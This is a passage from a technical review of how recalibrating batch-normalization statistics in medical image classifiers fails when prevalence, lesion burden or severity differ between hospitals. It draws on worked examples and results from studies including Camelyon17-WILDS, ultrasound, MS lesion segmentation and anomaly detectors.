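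### When correcting the scanner is worth it

The one-channel example gives a rough rule for when recalibration helps. Suppose the new scanner adds b to every value. The frozen model then calls patients ill if x + b is above 0, so the scanner has moved its threshold to −b on the original scale. Recalibration removes b but moves the threshold to 4π − 2. The average of sensitivity and specificity is highest at a threshold of 0 and falls equally in both directions. By that measure, recalibration is therefore better when

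|b| > 4|π − ½|

More generally, recalibration is worthwhile only if the scanner's offset is larger than about Δ|πT − πS|, the shift in the mean caused by the change in prevalence. At 5% prevalence, the offset would have to exceed 1.8, nearly half the distance between the healthy and ill groups. If the target's prevalence matches the source's, any offset makes recalibration worthwhile, ignoring the noise in estimating the statistics.

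The balanced ultrasound batches fit this rule. Recalibration lost 4.7 points at the original hospital, where there was no scanner difference to correct, and gained 6.4 at the second. The gap of about 11 points is not a reliable estimate of the benefit of correcting for the scanner, because the patients at the second hospital also differed in other ways and the figures from the original hospital probably rest on few images.

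Vianna and colleagues saw the same trade-off more clearly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They recalibrated on batches of 500 images and limited how many classes each batch contained. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with the frozen network.

| Classes in the batch | Clean images | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.6 | +25.2 |
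| 5 | −15.2 | +9.0 |
| 3 | −32.4 | −3.5 |
| 1 | −75.1 | −42.2 |

Recalibration never helped on clean images. With severe corruption, it was still worthwhile when half the classes were missing, but not when seven of the ten were missing.

They explain the single-class result by the geometry of the network's final layers. In a well-trained network, images of the same class form a tight cluster there, and different classes lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre. If a batch contains only cats, subtracting its mean shifts the cats along the direction that identifies them as cats, and many cross the decision boundary. The same subtraction would barely affect a dog, because the dog direction is nearly perpendicular to the shift. This agrees with their observation that the most common class in a batch lost the most accuracy, while rare or absent classes lost less or even improved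 slightly. In the two-group medical example, the minority group's accuracy also improves slightly, from 97.7% to more than 99.9% at 5% prevalence.

### Other tasks

A healthy person's blood sample is an unbalanced batch, because most of its white cells are usually neutrophils. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 large pretrained image networks on five types of white blood cell. They trained a simple classifier on the networks' final features for images from one dataset, then applied it to three datasets from other laboratories. They recalibrated by standardizing these final features with the target's mean and standard deviation. This uses the same formula as batch normalization but leaves any batch-normalization layers inside the networks unchanged.

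Recalibration was tested on six mixes of cells from each of three target datasets, for 18 scenarios. It helped when the cell types were balanced or only mildly unbalanced. It lowered the macro-F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every cell type equal weight) by 0.07 at a mix typical of a clinical blood count, and by 0.08 when neutrophils were even more dominant. It did harm in six of the 18 scenarios.

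A hospital without labels could not easily have detected the problem. Sharma and Tapadiva also tried choosing among the networks by how evenly each spread its predictions across the cell types. This worked almost perfectly on balanced data, but on unbalanced data the chosen network scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best one. Uneven predictions may indicate a bad network, but they may also be correct.

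Sleep recordings have a similar problem, because people spend different amounts of the night in each sleep stage. *SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 426 people to compare a network that centres each person's recording on its own average with a version that uses one average from the source data. Centring on the individual average lowered balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the sleep stages, from 66.3% to 64.9% in 394 patients, but raised it from 68.3% to 70.1% in 32 healthy people. The effects are small and in opposite directions, which is plausible when each person's average reflects both their mix of sleep stages and real differences in how their brain signals reach the electrodes.

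In *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled the class mix directly, but in a brain–computer interface rather than a diagnostic task. Volunteers imagined one of two movements, and the researchers reduced the number of examples of one movement to between 10% and 40% of the number for the other. Centring on the unbalanced data lowered accuracy by about the same amount across this range, whereas the one-channel model predicts larger losses at more extreme mixes. But the baseline was a different type of network, so the results do not isolate the effect of centring.

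*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) tested AdaBN itself on photographs of diseased rice leaves. AdaBN lowered the F1 score of ResNet-50 on all six pairs of datasets, by 0.119 on average. The loss tended to be larger when the two datasets differed more in their proportions of each disease. On the same pairs, MobileNetV2, a smaller network, gained 0.013 on average. These results support the theory only weakly, because there were only six pairs and they also differed in other ways.

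Unlike these four studies, the ultrasound study varied how many patients had a disease, so it provides the most direct evidence here, despite its small test sets.

### Which performance measures show the harm

Medical imaging studies often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If recalibration shifts and stretches all the scores in a batch by the same amount, neither their order nor the AUC changes. In the example with 5% prevalence, recalibration leaves the AUC at 99.8% but lowers the specificity from 97.7% to 58%.

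*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the AUC as, among other things, the average accuracy when the threshold is set at each case's score in turn. A clinic uses one threshold, chosen in advance, so its test can lose most of its specificity while the AUC stays the same.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) observed a similar threshold problem on mammograms, caused by a change of scanner rather than recalibration. They chose a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity were equal on one manufacturer's scanner and kept it for three others. The AUC held up well, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed substantially.

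To correct this, they adjusted the scores so that their distribution matched the one from the original scanner. This preserves the order of the scores, so it cannot change the AUC, but on one scanner it raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. The method assumes that prevalence is roughly the same on both scanners, so a large change in case mix could cause much the same errors as it does with recalibration.

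On the other two scanners, Youden's index hardly changed. On one of them, it was 0.599 before the correction and 0.594 after. Sensitivity and specificity still shifted, but a gain in one largely offset a loss in the other. Any measure that adds the two can hide these changes, so it is safer to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Balanced accuracy has the same weakness, and recalibration also removes its usual independence from prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 image classification tasks, treats balanced accuracy and AUC as independent of prevalence. That holds for a frozen model under pure label shift, but in the example, recalibration lowers balanced accuracy from 97.7% to 79% when 5% of patients are ill. Overall accuracy is even harder to interpret, since the frozen ultrasound network's accuracy ranged from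 52% to 92%.

The AUC can reveal the problem if it combines batches that were recalibrated separately. Suppose two patient lists of equal size have prevalences of 10% and 90%, and the AUC within each list is 99.8%. Recalibration shifts the scores on the two lists in opposite directions, so an ill patient on one list can score lower than a healthy patient on the other. The AUC for all the patients together is only 77%.

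In a deep network, recalibration shifts each channel by a different amount, so it can also change the order of the scores within a batch. We can still learn little about the threshold from a small change in AUC. Gu and colleagues moved a network for detecting prostate cancer on MRI from one centre to another, where its AUC was 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. Recalibration lowered it by 0.012. We cannot tell from these figures whether the share of men with a positive result rose, fell or stayed the same.

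The AUC is undefined for an all-healthy batch because there are no ill patients to compare with the healthy ones. Specificity at a fixed threshold can still be measured, and in the one-channel example it would be 50%, because half the patients would receive a false alarm.

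## Lesion size, severity and rare findings

The examples so far used a single value per channel for each patient, which suits a disease like fatty liver that changes most of an organ. But a tumour or a multiple sclerosis lesion may fill only a few per cent of the image, and a few large lesions can affect the statistics as much as many small ones.

### Counting positions instead of patients

In a channel that responds only inside lesions, the diseased share is the prevalence multiplied by the average lesion burden. A share of 2% could therefore come from a hospital where every patient has lesions filling 2% of the image, or from one where a tenth of the patients have lesions filling 20%. Recalibration would give this channel the same statistics at both hospitals.

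Suppose healthy tissue produces values around 0 and lesions produce values around 5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mixture formulas then give the following statistics.

| Diseased share | Example of such a batch | Mean | Standard deviation (SD) | Lesion, in SDs above the mean | Healthy noise, in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 in 100 ill, lesions fill 2% | 0.001 | 0.12 | 41 | 0.82 |
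| 0.2% | 1 in 10 ill, lesions fill 2% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 20 | 0.41 |
| 2% (source) | 1 in 2 ill, lesions fill 4% | 0.1 | 0.71 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| 20% | everyone ill, lesions fill 20% | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The later layers were trained on lesions at 6.9 standard deviations. If the hospital recalibrates on a batch with a 20% lesion share, the same lesions reach only 2.0. With a 0.02% share, they reach 41, and the healthy noise is nearly six times as large as it was in training.

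Whether this causes errors depends on the next layer's threshold. Suppose that layer treats a position as lesion if its value is above 2.5, halfway between healthy tissue and lesion. At the source, this threshold is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. After recalibration at a 20% lesion share, the same cutoff corresponds to an original value of 7.8, above the lesion value, so the network misses every lesion in the batch. In this example, the network misses all lesions once their share exceeds about 8%, four times the source share.

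At a 0.02% share, the cut-off falls to an original value of 0.42. Healthy noise would produce only about four false positives in a 512 × 512 feature map. But edge tissue that responds a tenth as strongly as the lesion (0.5) is now above the cut-off, so the network would draw the lesion too large. In a more sensitive layer, with a cut-off one standard deviation above the source mean, 11% of healthy positions would exceed the cut-off after recalibration, compared with practically none in the frozen model.

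The harm here comes from the standard deviation, whereas at Hospital A, where each patient had one value, nearly all of it came from the mean. At a 20% share, replacing only the mean would leave lesions 5.7 standard deviations above it, still over the cut-off. Replacing only the standard deviation would put them 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, below the cut-off.

A stronger response to lesions doesn't help much, because it also increases the standard deviation. Lesions contribute more than half the variance once their share exceeds about 0.04%. Well above that share, their distance from the mean is close to √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, where p is the diseased share, regardless of how strongly the channel responds to them. This distance is 7 standard deviations when p is 2% and 2 when p is 20%.

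### Why a rare lesion usually survives

Recalibrating on mostly healthy scans usually makes a rare lesion stand out rather than averaging it away. A lesion that fills 2% of one scan in a batch of 100 makes up 0.02% of the batch. It moves the mean by only 0.001 and raises the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.12, so it ends up far above everything else in the batch. The danger in such a batch is false alarms elsewhere.

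Normalization can still remove a rare lesion's signal if the batch is small. A group that makes up a share p of the values can lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean. Near the end of a classifier, where a channel may have one value per image, a single ill patient among n has p = 1/n, so the limit is √(n − 1). That is 9.9 standard deviations in a batch of 100, 3.9 in a batch of 16 and 1.4 in a batch of 3. For a patient normalized alone, the limit is 0, because the patient's value is the mean.

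Something similar can happen in earlier layers. Deep feature maps have few positions, and each draws on a large part of the image, so a lesion can affect a larger share of positions than of pixels. If a lesion affects 16 of the 64 positions in an 8 × 8 map and the hospital recalibrates on that scan alone, the average activation at those 16 positions can be at most 1.7 standard deviations above the channel's mean.

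Lesions in other patients can also hide a faint one. Suppose a faint lesion produces a value of 1 instead of 5. With the source statistics, it lies 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. In a batch where large, bright tumours make up 20% of positions, the mean is also 1, so the faint lesion no longer stands out. A metal implant or a patch of contrast agent that activated the same channel could have the same effect.

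### Detecting anomalies by comparison with the batch

*Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector that relies on rare cases standing out. In its simplest form, it standardizes an image's features with the batch's own means and standard deviations, then sums their squares. A high total means the image is unlike most of the batch.

Their full method, Adaptive Centered Representations (ACR), also trains the network for this task. Each training batch draws about 80% of its images from one class and the rest from others, and the majority class changes from batch to batch. The network learns to place the majority near a fixed centre and everything else further away. One of their motivating examples is a hospital with a new imaging technology or unfamiliar patients, where the batch would show what normal looks like.

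ACR assumes that most of each batch is normal, and the two-group example shows why. If the groups are well separated and a fraction p of cases are anomalies, the anomalies lie about √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean and normal cases about √(p/(1 − p)). The two distances are equal when p is 50%. Above that, normal cases lie farther from the mean than anomalies do.

To show that the assumption is reasonable, Li and colleagues bound the probability that at least half of a random batch of B images is anomalous by exp(−2B(½ − p)²), where p is the proportion of anomalous images in the population. With 10% anomalies and 30 images per batch, this is less than 1 in 10,000. The bound covers only chance variation in sampling from a mostly normal population, so it does not apply at a place like the liver transplantation centre, where 71% of the patients had the disease.

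The table shows the AUC of one version of ACR as the share of anomalies rises.

| Anomalies | Photographs with added noise | Organ images | Computer network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87.7% | 79.0% | 74.0% |
| 5% | 86.3% | 77.7% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 85.6% | – | 71.2% |

ACR's performance declines slowly as the proportion of anomalies in a batch rises to 20%. The reported explanation is that anomalies make it less clear what is normal and make the batch statistics noisier. These results don't show how ACR would perform on a heavily diseased batch.

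The only medical test in the table uses OrganA, a dataset of organ images in 11 classes. The network was trained on nine classes and tested on finding images of the wrong organ in batches from the other two. A second version of ACR did slightly better, with an AUC of 81.1% at 1% anomalies and 78.3% at 10%. Several large pretrained networks scored between 51% and 55%, barely above guessing. The result is impressive because the network had never seen either organ, but a different organ is a much bigger change than a small tumour in the same organ.

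Recalibration does not give an ordinary network this ability. The comparison network was a ResNet-152 trained on everyday photographs, which scored each image by how far its features lay from the origin. On the noisy photographs with 1% anomalies, its AUC fell from 75.6% with stored statistics to 62.5% with statistics from the test batch. Nearly every image in such a batch belongs to one class, so this loss resembles the one that Vianna and colleagues found on single-class CIFAR-10 batches. ACR, by contrast, trains on batches dominated by one class from the start.

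The AUC rose with batch size, as the √(n − 1) limit would suggest. With exactly one anomaly per batch, it was 66.4% for batches of 3, 77.9% for 6, 82.3% for 11 and 84.8% for 16.

ACR also has to handle batches with no anomalies. To find small defects in photographs of industrial products, it compares patches from the same position in different photographs. At some positions, none of the products has a defect, so ordinary variation alone sets the scale. Li and colleagues therefore add artificial noisy samples to each batch, which keep the scores of the normal patches low, and then discard the noisy samples' scores. With this step, ACR reached a pixel-level AUC of 92.5%, compared with 85.1% for the best competing method. An all-healthy screening batch has the same problem, but a frozen model does not need synthetic tumours added to the batch.

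A detector of this kind flags whatever is unusual, including healthy people with uncommon anatomy. They warn that it may discriminate against under-represented groups.

*BatchNorm-based Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to surveillance video, using distance from the batch-normalization mean as part of the anomaly score. Half the videos in each training batch contain an abnormal event, but most short snippets are normal, just as half the patients can be ill while lesions fill only 2% of the positions. At test time, the method uses long-run averages from training because they are less sensitive to abnormal snippets than the statistics of a single batch.

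Detection also depended on the batch in a study of brain tumours, but by a different mechanism. In *In-Batch Relational Features Enhance Precision in an Unsupervised Medical Anomaly Detection Task*, Githinji, Gul and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress and reconstruct healthy MRI slices. Such a network reconstructs tumours poorly, so a large reconstruction error suggests disease. They added a layer that combines each slice's internal representation with those of the most similar slices in its batch of 16.

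| Similar slices used | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 62% |
| 6 | 84% | 63% |
| 12 | 90% | 78% |

Average precision summarizes, across all thresholds, the share of flagged slices that contain tumours. At the chosen threshold, adding 12 similar slices raised precision from 70% to 77%, while sensitivity fell only from 92% to 91%, so the extra context mainly reduced false alarms.

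This experiment varied how much of the batch the network used, so we cannot tell from it what happens when most of the batch is diseased. The dataset also combines three image collections, and the healthy slices came from one of them, so some of the apparent ability to detect tumours could come from differences between the collections.

### Severity when prevalence stays the same

Two hospitals can have the same number of ill patients and still have different statistics, because the disease is more advanced at one of them. Suppose again that each patient has one value, but divide the ill group into mild and severe cases. Healthy patients average −2, mild cases +1 and severe cases +3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the cut-off is 0. At the source, half the patients are ill and half of those have severe disease, so the mean is 0. The frozen model detects 84% of mild cases.

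At a hospital where prevalence is still 50% but 90% of the ill patients have severe disease, the mean is 0.4. Recalibration moves the effective cut-off to that value, and sensitivity for mild cases falls to 73%. If 90% of the ill patients have mild disease instead, the cut-off moves to −0.4, which raises sensitivity for mild cases to 92% but lowers specificity from 97.7% to 94.5%.

These are modest changes, but severity and prevalence often rise together. On a ward where 95% of patients are ill and 90% of those have severe disease, the cut-off moves to about 2.6, and the recalibrated model detects only 6% of mild cases. Overall sensitivity would be much higher, because the model still detects two thirds of severe cases, which far outnumber the mild ones.

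We can also read the two-subgroup example from Burns and Steinhardt as a change in severity, with the subgroup at −9 as severe disease and the one at −1 as mild disease. The frozen model correctly classifies 84% of mild cases. When severe cases grow from half to three quarters of the ill group, recalibration lowers that accuracy to 5%. The effect is so large because they normalize one class by itself, which a hospital could not do without labels. Healthy patients in the batch would dilute the effect.

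Severe disease can also change a large area of the image, as when fluid fills much of a lung. Burns and Steinhardt tested a rough analogue of this by covering the outer 75% of photographs with a black border. Accuracy fell from 65.0% with the frozen network to 52.5% with the recalibrated one on CIFAR-10, and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

They explain the loss with a channel that has just two positions, both averaging 4 at the source. The first position distinguishes the classes, which average 2 and 6 there, with a cut-off of 4. The second carries no information about the class. If a border sets the second position to 0 and leaves the first unchanged, the channel's mean falls from 4 to 2. Recalibration then adds 2 at both positions to restore the mean. This moves the centre of the lower class to the cut-off, so half of that class falls on the wrong side.

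The effect was visible in the real network's feature maps. An early layer responded weakly to the border, so recalibration made the middle of the picture too bright. In a deeper layer, the border produced high values, and recalibration made the middle too dark. Large areas of diseased tissue could distort the rest of a scan in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because the border was identical in every photograph and covered things the network needed, whereas diseased tissue is usually what the network is meant to detect.

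### Instance normalization and a patient's own lesions

Instance normalization computes statistics from each image separately, so prevalence has no effect, but the image's own lesion burden has an even larger one. In the lesion channel above, a patient whose lesions fill 20% of the image gets the statistics in the 20% row. A healthy patient's image has a standard deviation of 0.1, so after normalization its noise is seven times as large as the healthy noise in the source batch.

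A network trained with instance normalization is exposed to this variation during training and can learn to allow for it, but only to a limited extent with a single channel. When lesions fill half the image, they lie only 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, so the cut-off must be lower than that to detect them. With a cut-off of 0.9 standard deviations, about 18% of positions in a lesion-free image would be false positives. Real networks can compare many channels, which should help, though how much would need to be measured.

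Zhang and colleagues trained UNISELF to segment multiple sclerosis lesions using brain scans of five people from one scanner. UNISELF computes separate normalization statistics for each slice of a scan. They tested it on three datasets from other sites, including 93 people scanned on nine scanners. Slice-by-slice statistics gave better segmentation scores on these datasets than stored batch-normalization statistics. In an example with motion artefacts, networks with stored statistics outlined too little lesion tissue.

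They also tried slice-by-slice statistics on a network trained with ordinary batch normalization. On test scans from the original scanner, it scored about as well as networks trained with instance normalization, provided that training had included examples with missing MRI sequences. We would expect a network trained on pooled statistics to score worse if lesion burden badly distorted each slice's statistics, so the effect may be small in multiple sclerosis, where lesions usually occupy little of the brain. It may be larger in breast tumours, since Joshi and colleagues found that recalibrating on one scan at a time lowered the Dice score.

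An average score could still hide a problem in people with very many or very few lesions. The main results from Zhang and colleagues compare sites, missing sequences and image artefacts, but do not divide patients by lesion load. A quarter of their overall score comes from the correlation between predicted and true lesion volumes. This is a limited check on burden, because the correlation would be perfect even if a network predicted exactly half the true volume for every patient.

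They also plotted the mean and variance of the normalized features from different sites. The sites formed separate clusters with stored statistics, but not with statistics computed for each slice (instance normalization). This is weak evidence that the features had become comparable, because instance normalization sets each channel's mean and variance in every slice and so removes those differences by design. The plot would look much the same whether the differences came from scanners or lesions.

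UNISELF's other main component may protect it from false alarms in lesion-free slices. It analyses each scan in 24 orientations, accepts a new lesion only where more than 16 of the predictions agree, and then extends the lesion into neighbouring positions where more than 7 agree. Random noise would rarely produce such agreement, so good results from the complete system don't show that instance normalization alone handles healthy slices well.

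*Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (Iantsen, 2025) tested a related choice for tumours, namely how to standardize an MRI scan before it enters a network that already uses instance normalization. Using the mean and standard deviation of each patch instead of the whole scan raised the Dice score from 0.689 to 0.725 on scans taken before radiotherapy, and from 0.698 to 0.712 on scans taken during treatment.

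More local statistics could make a large tumour harder to see if it filled much of the patch. These patches measured about 16 × 16 × 13 cm, so a 30 cm³ tumour would fill only about 1% of one. Most of the gain before treatment came from diseased lymph nodes, whose score rose from 0.705 to 0.768, while the score for the main tumour rose only from 0.672 to 0.682.

The comparison does not separate small tumours from large ones, and its Dice score gives small ones very little weight. The score adds up overlap and volume across all patients before dividing, so one 100 cm³ tumour counts about as much as ten 10 cm³ tumours. A method could miss several small tumours and still score well.

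### Training samples and missing comparisons by lesion size

The way researchers choose training images can also change the share that show disease. Zhang and colleagues trained only on slices that contained at least part of a lesion, and Iantsen chose patches so that 90% contained tumour. This is sensible because a network learns little about lesions from images without any. But if such a network used batch normalization, its stored statistics would come from images that show disease more often than those in the hospital's complete scans.

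Recalibrating on complete scans would then change the statistics even with the same patients and scanner. Suppose lesions fill 2% of the area of the training slices, but only a third of the slices in a full scan contain any. The lesion share falls to 0.7%, and in the lesion channel above, recalibration makes the noise from healthy tissue 1.7 times as large.

Burns and Steinhardt measured a similar effect with photographs. Random cropping had added black edges to some training pictures, but the test pictures had none. Recalibrating on these test pictures lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet. When they applied the same random cropping while computing the new statistics, accuracy rose to 94.8% and 64.0%. A hospital can copy a network's cropping and padding, but to select slices with lesions, someone must already have found the lesions.

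Two studies that might have shown how much lesion size matters did not test it. One, *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (Dong, Konz and colleagues, 2024), recalibrated batch-normalization networks on one image at a time, across 24 combinations of source and target. The average Dice score rose from 64.0% with stored statistics to 68.8% with the test image's own. But the networks segmented normal anatomy (the grey matter of the spinal cord, the lungs and the blood vessels of the retina), so the study had no segmented lesions to compare by size.

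Its results do show that one image's statistics can be unreliable even without disease. Using the image's own statistics raised the Dice score from 34.0% to 47.3% for spinal cord networks trained at one site, but lowered it from 75.3% to 63.2% for those trained at another. In one example, a network that relied mainly on the test image's statistics included tissue outside the grey matter with high confidence. The lesion example predicts that a small structure will get too large an outline when its share is low, but one picture can't confirm that this was the cause.

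The large benchmark by Yu and colleagues includes tumours and other lesions. It reports results by type of imaging and adaptation method, and for brain tumours also by tumour region, but not by lesion size. Methods that align internal features raised the average Dice score for brain tumours from 0.595 to 0.627, but we can't tell whether scores for small tumours improved.

The benchmark's twenty methods do not include simple recalibration. The closest is TENT, but it also adjusts γ and β to make the network's predictions more confident, so its results would not isolate the effect of new statistics. Discarding the pathology patches with almost no tumour also removed the images where, based on the lesion example, the most false alarms would be expected.

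## Evidence from tumour-patch benchmarks

A benchmark with the same case mix at every hospital cannot show the harm that a change in case mix causes. Camelyon17-WILDS, a standard test of whether a pathology network still works at a new hospital, has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital. Recalibration does well on balanced data like this, but about 95% of the tissue patches on a real slide are normal.

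### Balanced patches from unbalanced slides

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made the dataset from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Pathologists had outlined the areas where breast cancer had spread to the nodes. A whole slide is too large for most networks, so the network instead receives a patch of 96 × 96 pixels and predicts whether the central 32 × 32 square contains any tumour. Three hospitals supply the patches for training, a fourth supplies those for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies those for testing. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

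They sampled the patches as follows:

1. Reduce each slide to a quarter of its width and height, then cut it into overlapping patches whose central squares do not overlap.
2. Label a patch as tumour if at least one pixel of its central square is tumour. Label it as normal if the square has no tumour and at least 20% normal tissue. Discard the rest.
3. Keep the tumour patches and draw normal ones at random until each hospital has equal numbers of both. (One slide had more tumour than normal patches, so they discarded some of its tumour patches.)

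This makes accuracy easy to interpret. On patches in their natural proportions, a network could score 95% by calling everything normal.

Balancing also removed a real difference between the hospitals. Nearly all the tumour patches stayed in the dataset, so their number roughly measures how much tumour the slides contained. The fifth hospital has 85,054 patches and the fourth has 34,904, and half of the patches at each are tumour. The fifth hospital's ten slides therefore had about 2.4 times as much tumour as the fourth's. Recalibration on whole slides would probably have reflected this difference, but the benchmark's tumour share is the same at both hospitals.

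### Recalibration on balanced patches

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) reports the most favourable result for recalibration on Camelyon17 slides. A ResNet-18 trained on one hospital's patches reached 99.3% accuracy there. At the other four hospitals, the frozen network averaged 55.8%, barely better than guessing. Recalibration raised this average to 84.0%, and most of the gain required very few patches.

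| Unlabelled target patches per class | Frozen | Recalibrated | BUFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 55.8% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| 50 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| 500 | 55.8% | 83.9% | 89.1% |
| All (more than 15,000) | 55.8% | 84.0% | 89.7% |

Five patches per class means five with tumour and five without, so someone needed labels to choose the patches, even though the network never saw the labels. If a hospital instead took ten patches at random from slides that were 95% normal, it would get no tumour patches about 60% of the time and exactly five about 6 times in 100,000.

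The experiment therefore resembles Hospital B in the earlier example, where the scanner changed and the prevalence did not. It is good evidence that recalibration can correct much of a change in staining, but not that a hospital could get the same gain by recalibrating on its own unsorted slides.

BUFR, Eastwood and colleagues' method, depends more on balanced classes. It stores a histogram of each feature's values at the source, then retrains the network, starting with the earliest layers, until the target's histograms match. This helps when only the measuring equipment has changed, which is the case they designed it for. But a feature that responds to tumour should have a different histogram when 5% of patches contain tumour than when half do, so matching the two histograms would distort the feature.

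### Batches that lack a class

In *FUSION*, Chattopadhyay, Gehlot and Singhal (2022) trained a network on one Camelyon17 hospital and recalibrated it batch by batch at the other four. They kept the hospitals, patches and network the same and changed only how the patches were grouped, comparing batches that each represented the whole test set with batches that did not and could lack some classes. The table shows balanced accuracy for an EfficientNet-B0 trained with random colour changes, which make a network less sensitive to staining.

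| Target hospital | Frozen | Recalibrated, representative batches | Recalibrated, unrepresentative batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 53.8% |
| C1 | 75.3% | 83.4% | 53.0% |
| C3 | 85.3% | 91.7% | 53.8% |
| C4 | 82.0% | 94.8% | 51.9% |

The frozen network worked well at C0, but recalibrating it on unrepresentative batches reduced its performance almost to chance. When trained without the colour changes, the frozen network scored between 49% and 64%. Recalibration gave scores of 72% to 92% with representative batches and 52% to 53% with unrepresentative ones.

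Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not report what share of the patches in the unrepresentative batches were tumour. The scores are what we would expect if most batches contained only one class, which could happen if the patches were stored in order of diagnosis. The recalibrated network would then label a similar share of patches as tumour in each batch, whichever class it contained, as it did with the all-healthy and all-fatty ultrasound batches. Balanced accuracy would therefore be close to 50%.

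The same study also tested networks that outline tumours in images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The grouping changed their Dice score by less than 0.4 points at every hospital. The study's explanation is that a single large image already contains more than one kind of tissue. This protects against batches with only one class, but the tumour share can still differ from the source's. At C4, recalibration lowered the Dice score from 50.5% to about 38% with either grouping. We can't tell whether a difference in tumour share contributed, and the frozen network's score varied a lot between training runs.

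This is the clearest pathology evidence that the make-up of a batch matters. However, it probably compares mixed batches with extreme ones, so we can learn little from it about the more ordinary case of a hospital that recalibrates on a large set with 5% tumour.

### Training with naturally skewed patches

A later version of the benchmark includes tumour and normal patches in roughly their natural proportions. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added about three million unlabelled patches from the same five hospitals. For the test hospital, they drew 6,667 patches at random from each of 90 slides, none of which had supplied test patches. They expected these 600,030 patches to be about 95% normal, as in the labelled slides before balancing.

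They then compared several ways of using the unlabelled patches. Every method also trained on the balanced, labelled patches from the three source hospitals, and the test set was balanced too.

| Method | Use of the unlabelled patches | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | None | 82.0% |
| CORAL | Makes the means and covariances of source and target features more alike | 77.9% |
| DANN | Trains the features so that a second classifier cannot tell source from target | 68.4% |
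| Pseudo-Label | Trains on the network's own predictions, updated at every batch | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | As above, but applies the prediction for a lightly altered patch to a heavily altered copy | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | Trains a new network on the predictions of a fully trained one | 86.7% |
| SwAV | Learns features from the unlabelled patches first, then trains on the labelled ones | 91.4% |

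The results for CORAL and DANN fit the idea that matching removes signs of disease. Both methods push a target with about 5% tumour to resemble a source with 50%. CORAL is especially close to recalibration because it matches means and variances as well as the covariances between features. In the earlier one-channel example, the same difference in prevalence reduced balanced accuracy after recalibration by about 19 points.

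CORAL's accuracy was 4 points lower than that of plain training, but this could be chance, because each method's accuracy varied by about 7 points between runs. If each method had ten runs, the number Koh and colleagues ask for on this dataset, the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. DANN's drop of nearly 14 points is less likely to be chance.

CORAL can also do harm when prevalence does not differ. In the original benchmark, it matched the three balanced training hospitals to one another and used no patches from the test hospital. It scored 59.5%, compared with 70.3% for plain training.

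Pseudo-Label and FixMatch also lost accuracy, although neither tries to match the hospitals' feature distributions. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating the predicted labels at every batch may hurt, since Noisy Student uses similar ideas but updates the labels much more slowly. Noisy Student and SwAV both gained accuracy from the same skewed patches, so the patches contain useful information about the new hospital's staining, and a method can use it without making the overall distributions match.

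The methods also handled batch normalization differently. CORAL, DANN and Pseudo-Label put labelled and unlabelled patches into the same batch, with 3, 7 or 15 unlabelled patches for every labelled one. If the unlabelled patches were 5% tumour, the whole batch would be about 16%, 11% or 8% tumour. Noisy Student and SwAV normalized labelled and unlabelled patches separately. Some of the difference in accuracy could come from this choice.

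All six methods change the network's weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about recalibration. If the skew caused their errors, CORAL and DANN should have classified too many normal patches as tumour, but average accuracy does not distinguish false alarms from missed tumours.

### The same algorithms on skewed and balanced patches

The study behind the SCM II simulation made a more direct comparison by running two matching algorithms on Camelyon17-WILDS, first with the 600,000 skewed patches from the test hospital and then with its 85,000 balanced patches, whose labels were withheld. One algorithm, DIP, was also used in the simulation. The other, JointDIP, matches DIP's features jointly with a second set of features, chosen because they behave the same way within each class at all the source hospitals. Both algorithms used the three source hospitals together.

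| Algorithm | Test accuracy, skewed patches | Test accuracy, balanced patches | Validation accuracy, skewed patches | Validation accuracy, balanced patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIP | 81.2% | 88.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| JointDIP | 82.7% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 91.7% |

Averaged over ten runs, the balanced patches raised test accuracy by 7.5 points for DIP (about 2.4 standard errors) and 9.2 points for JointDIP (about 4.8 standard errors). The amount of data can't explain these gains, because there were only about a seventh as many balanced patches.

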